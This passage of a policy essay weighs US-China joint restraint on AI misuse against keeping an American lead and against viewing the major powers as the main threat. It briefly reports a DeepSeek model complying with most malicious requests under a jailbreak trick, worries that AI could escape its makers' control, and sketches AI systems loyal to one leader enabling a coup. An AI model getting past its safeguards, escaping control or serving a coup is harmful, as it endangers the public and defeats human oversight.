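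An adjudicator in every device would also be a prime target for attackers, since a single flaw might expose systems in both countries. Each government would suspect the other of planting such a flaw. And because the adjudicator is itself an AI system, it would have to be more reliable than the systems it supervises. That would be hard to achieve if, as Friedman fears, AI may escape its makers' control.

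### Controlling chips, weights and access

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains a more practical plan for keeping dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Schmidt also wrote a book on AI with Mundie and Kissinger, and Kissinger wrote his 2023 essay with Allison. The best-known American proposals therefore come from a fairly small circle, and their agreement counts for less than it would if they had been developed independently.

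The plan begins with treating chips like enriched uranium. Sellers of advanced chips would apply for a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Inspectors would visit data centres and check the chips there against the declared stock, with help from tamper-evident cameras. Officials would confirm that worn-out chips were destroyed so that nobody could secretly resell them.

Software on the chip would back up the inspectors. A chip can estimate its location by timing signals from several known places, because signals take longer to arrive from further away. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to be accurate to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. A chip could switch itself off if it detected that it was in a forbidden country. It could also require regular cryptographic approval to keep working, so that a stolen chip would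 eventually stop. Hendrycks and colleagues claim only that these measures would reduce the number of working chips that smugglers deliver.

One argument for focusing on chips is the reported correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and the model's results on standard tests. This is good evidence that terrorists without many chips can't train a frontier model. But they don't need to train one if they can download one, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Controls on chips would still limit how many copies a gang could run at once, which matters for a large hacking campaign but much less for someone who needs one good answer about a virus.

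For that reason the more important proposal is for governments to agree never to allow publication of the weights of models above certain levels of capability, such as the skill of an expert virologist. The three authors also want companies to protect unpublished weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. They advise against trying to secure the weights against China, which could take years and would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They think Chinese theft of the weights would be bad, but publication would be worse, because anyone could then use them indefinitely.

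They recommend several layers of protection for models that stay on a company's servers. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities, so that a genuine virologist could get help that an anonymous account could not. Governments would test these safeguards. Developers would also be presumed partly liable if someone used their model to cause serious harm, which would give them a reason to keep improving the safeguards without waiting for a regulator.

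Each government could do most of this alone. It needs the other mainly for tracking chips in both countries and for the ban on publishing dangerous weights, which fails if either country's developers ignore it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China may follow if the United States starts treating chips like uranium. They point to the American programme that helped secure nuclear and chemical materials in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed.

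China has reasons to hesitate that Russia did not have. The paper's example of smuggling is a firm in Singapore that sends chips illegally to China, so Beijing would be supporting a tracking system that also enforces an embargo against it. The paper also proposes that each power deter the other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects, with cyberattacks if necessary. If China took that threat seriously, it would be reluctant to tell the United States where its chips are.

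A person who wants to build a virus from an AI-generated design normally has to order the genetic material from a company. ChinaTalk's *US-China Biorisk Cooperation* recommends that the two countries start by screening such orders. Screening would work whichever model the attacker had used, and it would not require restricting chips or models. The United States has yet to do its part. The Trump administration dropped the previous administration's screening rules and promised tougher ones, and as of ChinaTalk's article Congress was still considering bills to require them.

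### What rivals could share at least risk

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways that working with a rival on AI safety could do harm. The research might make AI in general more capable, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant something harmful. They assess four kinds of technical work for these dangers and judge two of them easier to share.

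| Kind of work | What the rivals would share | A danger the authors identify | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it | One side hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Easier |
| Protocols | Written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident | One side shapes the standard to favour its own companies | Easier |
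| Infrastructure | Computing clusters or software for safety research | One side uses the equipment to build something harmful | Harder |
| Evaluation | Ways to test what a model can do | Tricks that bring out a model's best performance also improve the rival's models | Harder |

Verification suits cooperation because inspectors can confirm something both sides already claim to know without learning much else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries photographed each other's territory from aircraft using cameras of an agreed resolution. Protocols suit cooperation because they mostly record what everybody already knows. These judgements come from reasoning about each kind of work, without measuring the risks or trying to compare the benefits.

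The safest topics to share are often the least useful against bad actors. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could test models for false or biased content without revealing anything sensitive. Both governments would learn far more about the danger from gangs by testing whether a model can attack a power grid, but those tests could also reveal how each country attacks power grids and protects its own.

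A few topics are both fairly safe and directly useful. The two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should hear about it, which the September texts left open. They could write common standards for protecting model weights from thieves, as countries already do for cryptography, while each keeps its own security arrangements secret. They could also agree on the level of danger at which a developer should stop and take precautions. Bessent hopes to exchange best practices for testing models before release, which falls somewhere between protocols and evaluation. Telling Beijing when American developers test their models for hacking skill would be fairly safe, and much less risky than handing over the test itself.

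Researchers in the two countries already work together more than their governments do. Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. This shows that scientists can cooperate on published work, but it is weaker evidence that officials can share warnings that involve secrets.

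### Chinese proposals and the unofficial dialogues

The Chinese contributors to the Brookings collection also want cooperation, but would begin with smaller steps than Friedman or Hendrycks would. Qi proposes that both countries adopt basic safeguards in parallel, such as limits on what models will say about chemical and biological weapons. Regulators and research institutes would exchange some technical information, and unofficial groups would work through hypothetical crises together. He thinks repeated small projects would build habits of cooperation that a grand agreement could not create at the start.

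Zheng goes further, proposing regular government talks devoted to non-state actors and agreed "red lines" that Washington and Beijing would then take to other countries and the United Nations. He also wants the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance to take up the misuse of AI by non-state actors, and states to accept clearer duties to prevent it. He hopes this will eventually lead to a nonproliferation regime for AI.

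Both men resist broad controls on technology. Qi fears that such controls would hold back poorer countries, and wants any arrangement to include help for them. Zheng rejects blanket denial of technology but accepts limits on attackers' access to the most dangerous capabilities and the inputs they need. He might therefore support a narrow ban on publishing certain models, but would be less likely to support chip controls aimed at China.

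Proposals from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) often deal with the danger of war between states. One CISS text recommends that the two countries persuade Britain, France and Russia to join their 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons, and take it to the UN. That would be useful, but it would do nothing about criminals. Another CISS text warns that governments may mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. This concern is more relevant to joint restraint, since quick communication would help whether a malfunction or a criminal group caused the incident.

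Many of these ideas have come out of Track II dialogues. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits such talks with helping to prepare the official meeting in Geneva in 2024. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) draws on seven years of discussions with Tsinghua and describes cyber and biological attacks as shared concerns. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a trip to China before the Beijing summit to discuss the loss of human control over AI.

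The Brookings essays on non-state actors appeared early in 2026, and in May Bessent promised a protocol on the same subject. The timing suggests some influence, but American officials already had their own reasons for concern, including Anthropic's announcement about Mythos in April. People who join such dialogues tend to believe in cooperation already, so their agreement is weak evidence of what their governments will accept. The dialogues are more valuable as preparation, because when officials decide to talk, they can start from definitions and proposals that specialists on both sides have already argued over.

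### Modest and ambitious versions

In the modest version of joint restraint, the two governments share warnings and good practice, and each decides what to do at home. Chan's list for the Beijing summit, which Tech Policy Press endorses, consists of official channels, non-binding safety guidelines and limited exchanges about misuse and incidents. The September agreements also fit this version. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps meant to make rivals less secretive and accidental conflict less likely. The September agreements include no means of enforcement or verification.

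In the ambitious version, the two governments agree on common rules and impose them on everyone, including companies and countries that did not help write them. The Friedman-Mundie zone is the clearest example. Chan favours cooperation but told The Straits Times for *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

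Some proposals fall in between. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Thomas Greminger (2026), head of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), supports a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, in which states would agree on definitions of the worst dangers, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* proposes a common list of "ultimate risks", a threshold based on computing power, tests before release and incident reports. Countries would run separate but compatible systems. The compact would be easier to negotiate than Friedman's zone, but a threshold based on computing power would miss a smaller model trained specially for a dangerous task.

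The modest version of joint restraint requires little of either government and is already under way, but a gang with a capable model on its own machine could keep using it. Joint action would be the best restraint, rather than one useful measure among several, only if the two governments stopped at least some models from reaching such a gang.

The narrowest rule that could do so is Hendrycks and colleagues' proposed ban on publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. It would bind a limited number of developers and would not affect ordinary devices, so it avoids most of the objections to the trust adjudicator. But the governments would need a common test for when a model is as skilled as an expert virologist, and tests of dangerous skills are among the hardest things for rivals to share. China's AI industry also depends on releasing weights, and Beijing would have to forbid some releases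 before the models had hurt anyone.

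## The case for keeping a lead instead of making a bargain

A ban on publishing dangerous weights would leave the United States relying on the Chinese government to control Chinese developers. People who favor keeping a lead argue that this government is the most dangerous bad actor in AI, so a bargain with it about criminal gangs would not address the main threat. They want the United States and its allies to restrain the Chinese government by staying well ahead in AI.

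### The rival government as the bad actor

Scott Bessent holds this view even though he leads the AI talks with Beijing. He said in June 2026 that the "biggest risk" for America on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In November, he called the American laboratories' lead the best defence and added that attackers were already using the "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. The report does not identify the attackers. A lead might help against Chinese intelligence officers but do little against a gang that has downloaded a Chinese model.

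Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American companies to slow down, but he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the main passage on China from Amodei's September 2026 essay, in which he gives two reasons. Chinese developers might lose control of their systems by taking risks that he thinks American companies are carefully preventing. Even if they kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

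Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published during the Beijing summit, also argues that AI could make repression easier. Dictatorships have always needed many people to watch, censor and arrest everyone else, and some of them may refuse. AI could do much of that work without that risk. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, is more worried about war. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), he points to Chinese malware already inside American critical infrastructure, which he thinks China would probably use to cut off power if the two countries fought. Gangs can shut down hospitals, but few could carry out this kind of repression or wartime sabotage.

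Anthropic would also profit from the policies it recommends, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't make them false. Mint's *Anthropic vs. China*, an opinion column, argues that the company's fear of China is mixed with fear for its business, since cheap Chinese models undercut it. Other companies have done well while Washington worried about China. Scale AI, whose founder co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, got a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But Anthropic has given up some customers. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said it had stopped serving firms anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities.

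### How a lead is supposed to work

The first step is to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. Developers need chips to train models, serve customers, and run the experiments that lead to better training methods. A laboratory that can run ten experiments in the time a rival runs one will usually find more improvements, so a laboratory short of chips falls further behind over time. Anthropic expects this effect to grow as AI takes over more of the research.

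Anthropic thinks the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if it closed the remaining gaps. Chinese companies still get smuggled chips, rent others in foreign data centres, and distil American models. Washington moved against the rentals in November. But NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes Kyle Chan warning that Beijing can retaliate against tighter controls by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. He adds that American data centres depend on many Chinese components.

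The second step is for the leader to repair its own weaknesses before anyone else finds them. With the help of Mythos, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used those bugs to break into American computers. But 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind the American ones, so the owners of vulnerable systems have roughly that long to install the repairs.

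The third step is to spread the leader's rules along with its products. A foreign bank that rents an American model also gets the developer's safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic hopes that the best models will attract more partners, and that these partners will help set common rules. Kahl fears that Chinese models will carry the Communist Party's values into other countries in the same way.

This third step is the least certain, because buyers also care about price. Anyone can download most of the leading Chinese models for free, and the Chinese technology company Huawei has bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government. Kahl thinks that, apart from the race to build the most capable model, China is close behind the United States or ahead of it in almost every AI contest he considers, including the adoption of AI in industry. Bauschard makes the related criticism that Amodei never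 explains what a country has to lead in. The United States could have the best model while most foreign governments and factories used Chinese ones.

### The Chinese argument for self-reliance

Chinese officials also believe that a country with a lead in AI will use it against its rivals, but they have the United States in mind. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. It also reports that the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry" and said that many AI companies use distillation, and that the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In a longer passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered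 the Hardest Test*, the newspaper also described the essay as an attempt to shut China out of global AI governance.

Some of this is propaganda, but the complaint has substance. The United States decides which advanced chips a Chinese company may buy and can change that decision at any time. A Chinese hospital that wants to use AI to read scans can lose access to the best chips because Washington is worried about the Chinese army. NDTV reports that Amodei also wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". Such a lead has no limit, so China could not get the controls lifted by making its models safer or arresting more hackers.

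Beijing has responded by trying to depend on the United States as little as possible. Xi is putting money into every part of the AI industry, from chips to models, and the government has put self-reliance ahead of getting better models quickly. Washington has been willing to sell China the H200 chip, but Beijing has avoided it in order to build up China's own chipmakers, and Bessent describes a "paucity of orders".

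Pursuing self-reliance holds China back in the meantime. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, are short of both computing power and capital. It also describes national programmes that use AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, where the most capable model isn't always needed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, calls the Chinese strategy "fast follow". In this American reading of Beijing's plans, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips, and accepts models a year or two behind while it builds AI into robots, drones and missiles.

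Chinese officials also want the rules for AI to come from a body that the United States doesn't control. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution for AI, and opposes exclusive groups of countries and technological monopolies. KPBS reports that Xi has since called for a governance framework among Global South countries and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Qi Haotian's worry that broad controls would hold back poorer countries is part of the same argument. Many of those countries could never afford to train a frontier model, so a free Chinese one benefits them.

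The Chinese programme also has weaknesses as a way to restrain criminals. The UN General Assembly can recommend rules but can't make a developer follow them, and agreement among nearly 200 governments takes years. The open models that help a clinic in Kenya are also free for a gang to use. Beijing also puts economic pressure on other countries, for example through its restrictions on rare earths, so other governments have reason to doubt that it objects to coercion in principle.

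### What a lead does about criminals

A lead over China can delay a criminal who relies on Chinese open-weight models. Suppose a gang is waiting for a downloadable model as good at hacking as Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. If Chinese developers are six months behind and publish what they build, the gang gets its model in October 2026. If they are 18 months behind, it waits until October 2027.

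The extra year would be valuable if software makers and their customers used it. Many would probably waste it, judging by the owners whose firewalls still had weak passwords when an attacker broke into them in early 2026. The delay is harder to use against biological weapons, because nobody can patch the human body the way they patch software. Governments would have to use the year to work on vaccines, better outbreak detection and screening of orders for genetic material.

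The developer and its government decide whether a model becomes public, however long the delay. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving towards keeping their best models private, but 80,000 Hours found later in the year that most still published their best work. A lead over China also wouldn't stop an American developer from publishing a dangerous model.

Anthropic's paper warns that criminals could misuse open-weight models, but none of its three recommendations would restrict the publication of weights. The recommendations are to close the loopholes in the chip controls, stop distillation and promote American AI abroad. A strategy built on these recommendations would make Chinese open models less capable than they would otherwise be, but criminals could still use them.

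### Whether racing makes both sides careless

Supporters of joint restraint often argue that a race makes everyone careless. Anthropic agrees that a close race has this effect, because companies release models before testing them properly and governments put off regulation for fear of falling behind. It concludes that the United States should widen its lead so that its developers have time to be careful.

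The current American lead allows only a short slowdown. By Bauschard's account, Amodei thinks the democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, since otherwise Chinese developers would overtake them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that an extra "year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. American companies lead by about six and a half months, so they could gain only about half of the shorter period, and doing so would use up their whole lead.

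Amodei says that coordinated pacing need not end the United States' lead. That can be true only if Chinese developers slow down too, either because they lack chips or because their government has agreed to it. He had admitted the difficulty in January 2026, when he wrote that building AI carefully was in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian countries. Tangermann quotes the passage in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human*.

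Ordinary safety rules would reduce the US lead over China much less than a long slowdown would. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. The same post puts US computing power at ten times China's, and a 2% loss would reduce that to 9.8 times. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be badly wrong for safety testing to give China the lead.

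American politicians, though, do not act as if a lead gives them time. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). Both men believed their country was ahead and treated this as a reason to hurry. Anthropic's argument depends on a two-year lead calming them, which it may do, but there is little evidence for this so far. *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who fear a Chinese victory misread what Beijing can do. The title refers to the supposed Soviet lead in missiles around 1960, which turned out not to exist.

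Being behind hasn't made Chinese laboratories careful either. Anthropic reports that only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. An American government test centre found that one DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Both findings come from one side of the rivalry, and neither shows that the race is to blame. But a company short of chips and trying to catch up has an obvious reason to do less safety work.

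### Whether the lead brings Beijing to talk

In May 2026 Bessent told CNBC that Washington could have "wholesome discussions" with the Chinese about AI "because we are in the lead". He added that he did not think the discussions would be the same if China were as far ahead (Awesome Capital, *Bessent*, 2026). Lawder reports that Bessent also attributed Beijing's interest in guardrails to the American lead.

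The timing gives him some support. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and its paper quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared China to someone still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Officials who read such comparisons might well have wanted to know more about what the Americans had.

But the American lead was probably larger in 2024, when the Geneva talks produced nothing. Kahl said in November 2025 that the gap between the two countries' models had shrunk from one or two years to a matter of months. The dialogue and the incident channel came after the gap had shrunk. That doesn't fit a simple rule that a bigger lead produces better talks. Two rounds of diplomacy can't settle the question, though, especially as the trade truce and the summer's incidents with AI agents may also have helped bring about the dialogue and the channel.

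The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of nuclear weapons in 1946, when only the United States had them, but agreed to limits on missiles in 1972, when it had roughly caught up. A government that is far behind may see a proposed limit as a way to keep it there, and one that expects to catch up has reason to wait for better terms. According to VOA, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire says China remains close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

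Anthropic would answer that China should therefore be further behind, since it thinks talks go best when the American advantage is large. Bauschard warns that if Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain an overwhelming and permanent advantage, they might act first, for example against Taiwan or the American AI projects.

Bessent is probably right that the lead is one reason Beijing talks. But China's hold on rare earths also gives Washington a reason to talk. And even if the lead brings Chinese officials to a meeting, it may not persuade them to restrain their own companies.

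### A lead combined with narrow talks

Few people who want the United States to keep its lead reject talks altogether. Bessent thinks the two countries can compete over AI and still agree that a human should be involved in any major military operation. Amodei's plan ends with the United States and its allies trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". McGuire expects little from the current relationship, but he thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence in each other.

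Advocates of keeping a lead usually prefer to partner with other democracies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* covers an essay Amodei published in June and describes an alliance of democracies that uses supply chains and export controls to wall itself off from autocracies. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a grave danger. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. He concedes that the study did not cover political leaders, who are more used to dealing with governments they have criticized.

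None of the talks that supporters of this view accept would reduce the American lead. An incident channel doesn't require the United States to give up any chips, and the two countries can exchange testing methods without revealing how to build a better model. The same is true of everything Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026, so the agreements suit people who want to keep the lead as well as those who support modest joint restraint.

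The disagreement would become obvious if Beijing offered to ban the publication of any model as good at hacking as Mythos in exchange for more American chips. Someone who thinks gangs and terrorists are the greater danger would weigh the attacks prevented against the help the chips would give the Chinese army, and might accept. Someone more worried about the Chinese government would almost certainly refuse, because the trade would strengthen the worse actor to restrain a lesser one.

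Some proposals would give up far more than chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, wants a verified deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until about 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes one condition of the deal: data centres training frontier models would publish their designs and training methods, so any laboratory could copy what the leader had learned. Kokotajlo accepts this because he thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI in a race, in which case it would hardly matter which country had been ahead.

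## The case that the major powers are the main threat

People who argue for an American or a Chinese lead in AI assume that at least one of the two governments would use the best AI responsibly. A third group doubts that either would. This group counts governments as possible bad actors and considers the United States and China the most dangerous ones. It expects that an agreement between them about criminals would not reduce this greater danger.

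People who hold this view argue that an army can do more than a gang with the same AI model because it already has the satellites, weapons and staff that a gang lacks. In their view, the US and Chinese governments also have the strongest motives for harmful use, since each is preparing for a possible war with the other and can use AI to control its own citizens. Finally, governments write the rules and can exempt themselves. A gang that shuts down a hospital commits a crime in both countries, but an intelligence officer who does it on orders usually risks prosecution only in the other country.

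The first step can be true even if AI gives small groups the most uplift. Suppose a gang can do 1 unit of harm and an army can do 1,000. Making the gang ten times as dangerous adds 9 units, while making the army only 10% more dangerous adds 100. This example compares only the harm each could do, and judging which does more in practice requires counts of real attacks.

### Hedley Bull on the superpowers

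The Australian scholar Hedley Bull raised a similar doubt about the United States and the Soviet Union in his 1980 essay "The Great Irresponsibles?". He had argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that order among states depends on the great powers. According to E-International Relations, they provide it by managing their relations with one another, mainly by preserving the balance of power, and by using their superior strength over everyone else, either alone or together. Joint restraint by the United States and China would be a case of the two strongest powers using that strength together.

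Bull thought weaker states would accept this special role only if the great powers avoided causing disorder themselves, met some of the weaker states' demands for change, and gave the next rank of powers a share in decisions. The founders of the United Nations struck a similar bargain in 1945, when they gave five countries permanent seats and vetoes on the Security Council and expected them to keep the peace in return.

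In his 1980 essay, Bull asked whether the superpowers still deserved this role. Soviet troops had just invaded Afghanistan, and Washington had put aside a treaty limiting nuclear missiles. Bull grew disenchanted with both governments, but he didn't conclude that the world could do without great powers. *Bull's Political Vision* (2017) credits him with recognising that great powers can both sustain world order and undermine it.

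So far, joint restraint over AI does poorly on his conditions. Chinese malware is already in American infrastructure, and both countries spy on each other's networks. Qi Haotian asked that any arrangement include help for poorer countries, but the September texts on AI do not mention such help or give any other government a part in the dialogue. The Friedman-Mundie plan would bring in other countries only after Washington and Beijing had begun writing the rules.

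Other governments will care whether the rules are legitimate, though a gang won't, and some of those governments shelter the gang or host its servers. If they see joint US-China restraint as two powers protecting their own advantage, they have less reason to make arrests.

According to E-International Relations, if great powers manage weaker states simply by being stronger, Bull's orderly society of states is hard to distinguish from a world in which the strong do as they like. His conditions are meant to distinguish the two, but the great powers largely decide for themselves whether they have met them.

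### Whether only the rival is dangerous

Many Americans who want their country to lead in AI cite China's political system as a reason. Amodei's January 2026 essay describes China as an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state, though he concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from it. But autocracy describes how a government treats people inside its borders. Whether that government threatens other countries depends on whether it is aggressive, and democracies can be aggressive too.

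The United States is not obviously the safer power in that comparison. It invaded Iraq in 2003, and in the summer of 2026 it bombed Iran for 11 days in a row. NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* cites one senior official's account, which first appeared in The Wall Street Journal, that the president was in "revenge mode" at the time. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it threatens to take Taiwan by force and its coastguard has repeatedly used water cannon on Philippine ships.

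Each government can also make the other more dangerous without meaning to. If the United States builds drones to defend Taiwan, Chinese generals may see preparations for an attack and order more drones. American generals may then cite those orders as proof that the American drones were needed. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. Treating China as the only dangerous power makes it worse, because Americans then cannot see why China would be afraid.

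This criticism has limits. The Chinese government's repression at home does serious harm even if it never threatens an American, so that government remains a bad actor whichever country is more aggressive abroad. Autocracy may also make war more likely, since a leader who faces no opposition party or free press has fewer people to stop him from starting one. Still, the criticism undermines the assumption that AI would be safe in American hands simply because the United States is a democracy.

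### Military uses and military exemptions

Armies already use AI to find people and kill them. In *Mind the Gap*, Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker (2024) argue that policymakers have neglected this because they are preoccupied with the hypothetical danger that AI will help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal.

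The paper's main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza. According to the paper, they relied on error-prone personal information and contributed to a large number of civilian deaths. None is a foundation model, the general-purpose kind behind ChatGPT, and Israel is not one of the two major powers. The examples are good evidence that states use AI for killing, but only indirect evidence about what the United States and China do with their most advanced models.

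Khlaaf and colleagues connect commercial AI to military surveillance and targeting through personal data. A company trains a general-purpose model on text and pictures from the internet, including details of where people live and whom they know. A military contractor then trains the model further on military data, and the resulting model can help pick out people to watch or attack. The contractor Primer has advertised software that writes targeting reports from public sources, and Scale AI has pitched an "AI ammo-factory" to US Special Operations Command. Both examples come from sales pitches, and the software may have been less capable than the companies suggested.

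The paper also cites President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as an example of how rules can fail to cover armies. The order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no model had passed the threshold at the time, so the order in effect exempted the military's existing uses, along with nearly everybody else's. That makes it weak evidence of favouritism towards armies. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

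The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Pentagon has its own directive on autonomous weapons, but the 2023 version let the deputy defence secretary waive the required senior review when the military need was urgent. Bessent's protocol concerns only "nonstate actors", so it exempts governments. The Shenzhen understanding on human control does address the two armies, but neither side has explained how it will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

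Governments have some good reasons to exempt military AI from regulation. An enemy could learn what to expect from a public register of military AI, and the laws of war still apply to a soldier whose computer chose the target. But with these exemptions, a rule against publishing a dangerous model would not stop its developer from selling it to an army. For people who fear armies most, the rule would therefore restrain only the weaker bad actors.

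Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that keeping weights secret would even achieve the first of these aims. They point out that attackers can extract training data and model parameters by sending a model requests. This argument against secrecy seems too strong. Copying a model by querying it usually takes a great many requests, which gives the developer a chance to notice and close the account, whereas someone who downloads the weights gets everything at once.

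Some who see the major powers as the main threat favor removing personal data from training sets and keeping military AI separate from commercial models. These measures would also help against non-state actors, because a terrorist could use a commercial model to find targets just as an army could.

### Current programmes in the United States and China

On 30 September 2026, five days after Xi left Washington, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced Autonomous Warfare Command. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead it and that it will have some of the powers of a separate armed service. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the command's purpose as developing autonomous and robotic capabilities across all the services.

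The Pentagon wants to start a new combatant command for autonomous warfare by October 2027 but needs Congress's approval, according to *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026), an article on the news site Antiwar.com. The United States has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a type of task, and last created one in 2019, for space.

Owen West, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, will lead a preparatory effort called Project Agincourt. It brings soldiers, engineers and private companies together to build and revise systems quickly, and moves money and decisions closer to frontline units. Hegseth wants to test the systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, and then buy more of those that work. Combat is the most realistic test, but a system that fails there may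 kill the wrong people.

Hegseth's reasons come largely from Ukraine, where drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He wants large numbers of cheap autonomous systems alongside a few expensive weapons. He said that cheap computing, superintelligence and commercial manufacturing had spread low-cost precision strikes. Some armed groups can also obtain such cheap weapons, so supporters of joint restraint worry about the same technology he wants for the army.

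China publishes less about its programmes. Its 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards an "intelligentised" form, the Chinese military's term for fighting that depends on AI. In 2022 Xi told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities, and a parade in Beijing in September 2025 included combat drones, large underwater vehicles and four-legged robots. The parade is poor evidence of how well the equipment works, because governments use parades to show foreigners what they want them to see.

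In 2024 a group that included members of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science described a military assistant they had built on an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Publishing weights can therefore help a rival army as well as a gang, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues' ban might appeal to people who worry mainly about states.

More is publicly known about the American programmes partly because Congress has to approve and fund them. The difference in what is known is weak evidence of which country is further ahead or more willing to let machines kill.

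### How a few people could seize a state

A major power could also become more dangerous if a small group inside it took control. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove one of the oldest obstacles to seizing power, the need for other people's help. Someone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to obey him and officials to run the ministries, and they can refuse. In August 1991, the hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet Union failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

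The paper describes three ways AI could make such refusals irrelevant. In the first, a leader openly builds AI systems loyal to him personally. For example, a president could gradually replace infantry with armed robots that obey the commander-in-chief. If he then lost an election and ordered them to surround the legislature, he wouldn't need any soldier to agree. He could also replace officials with AI systems that carry out unlawful instructions without resigning or talking to journalists.

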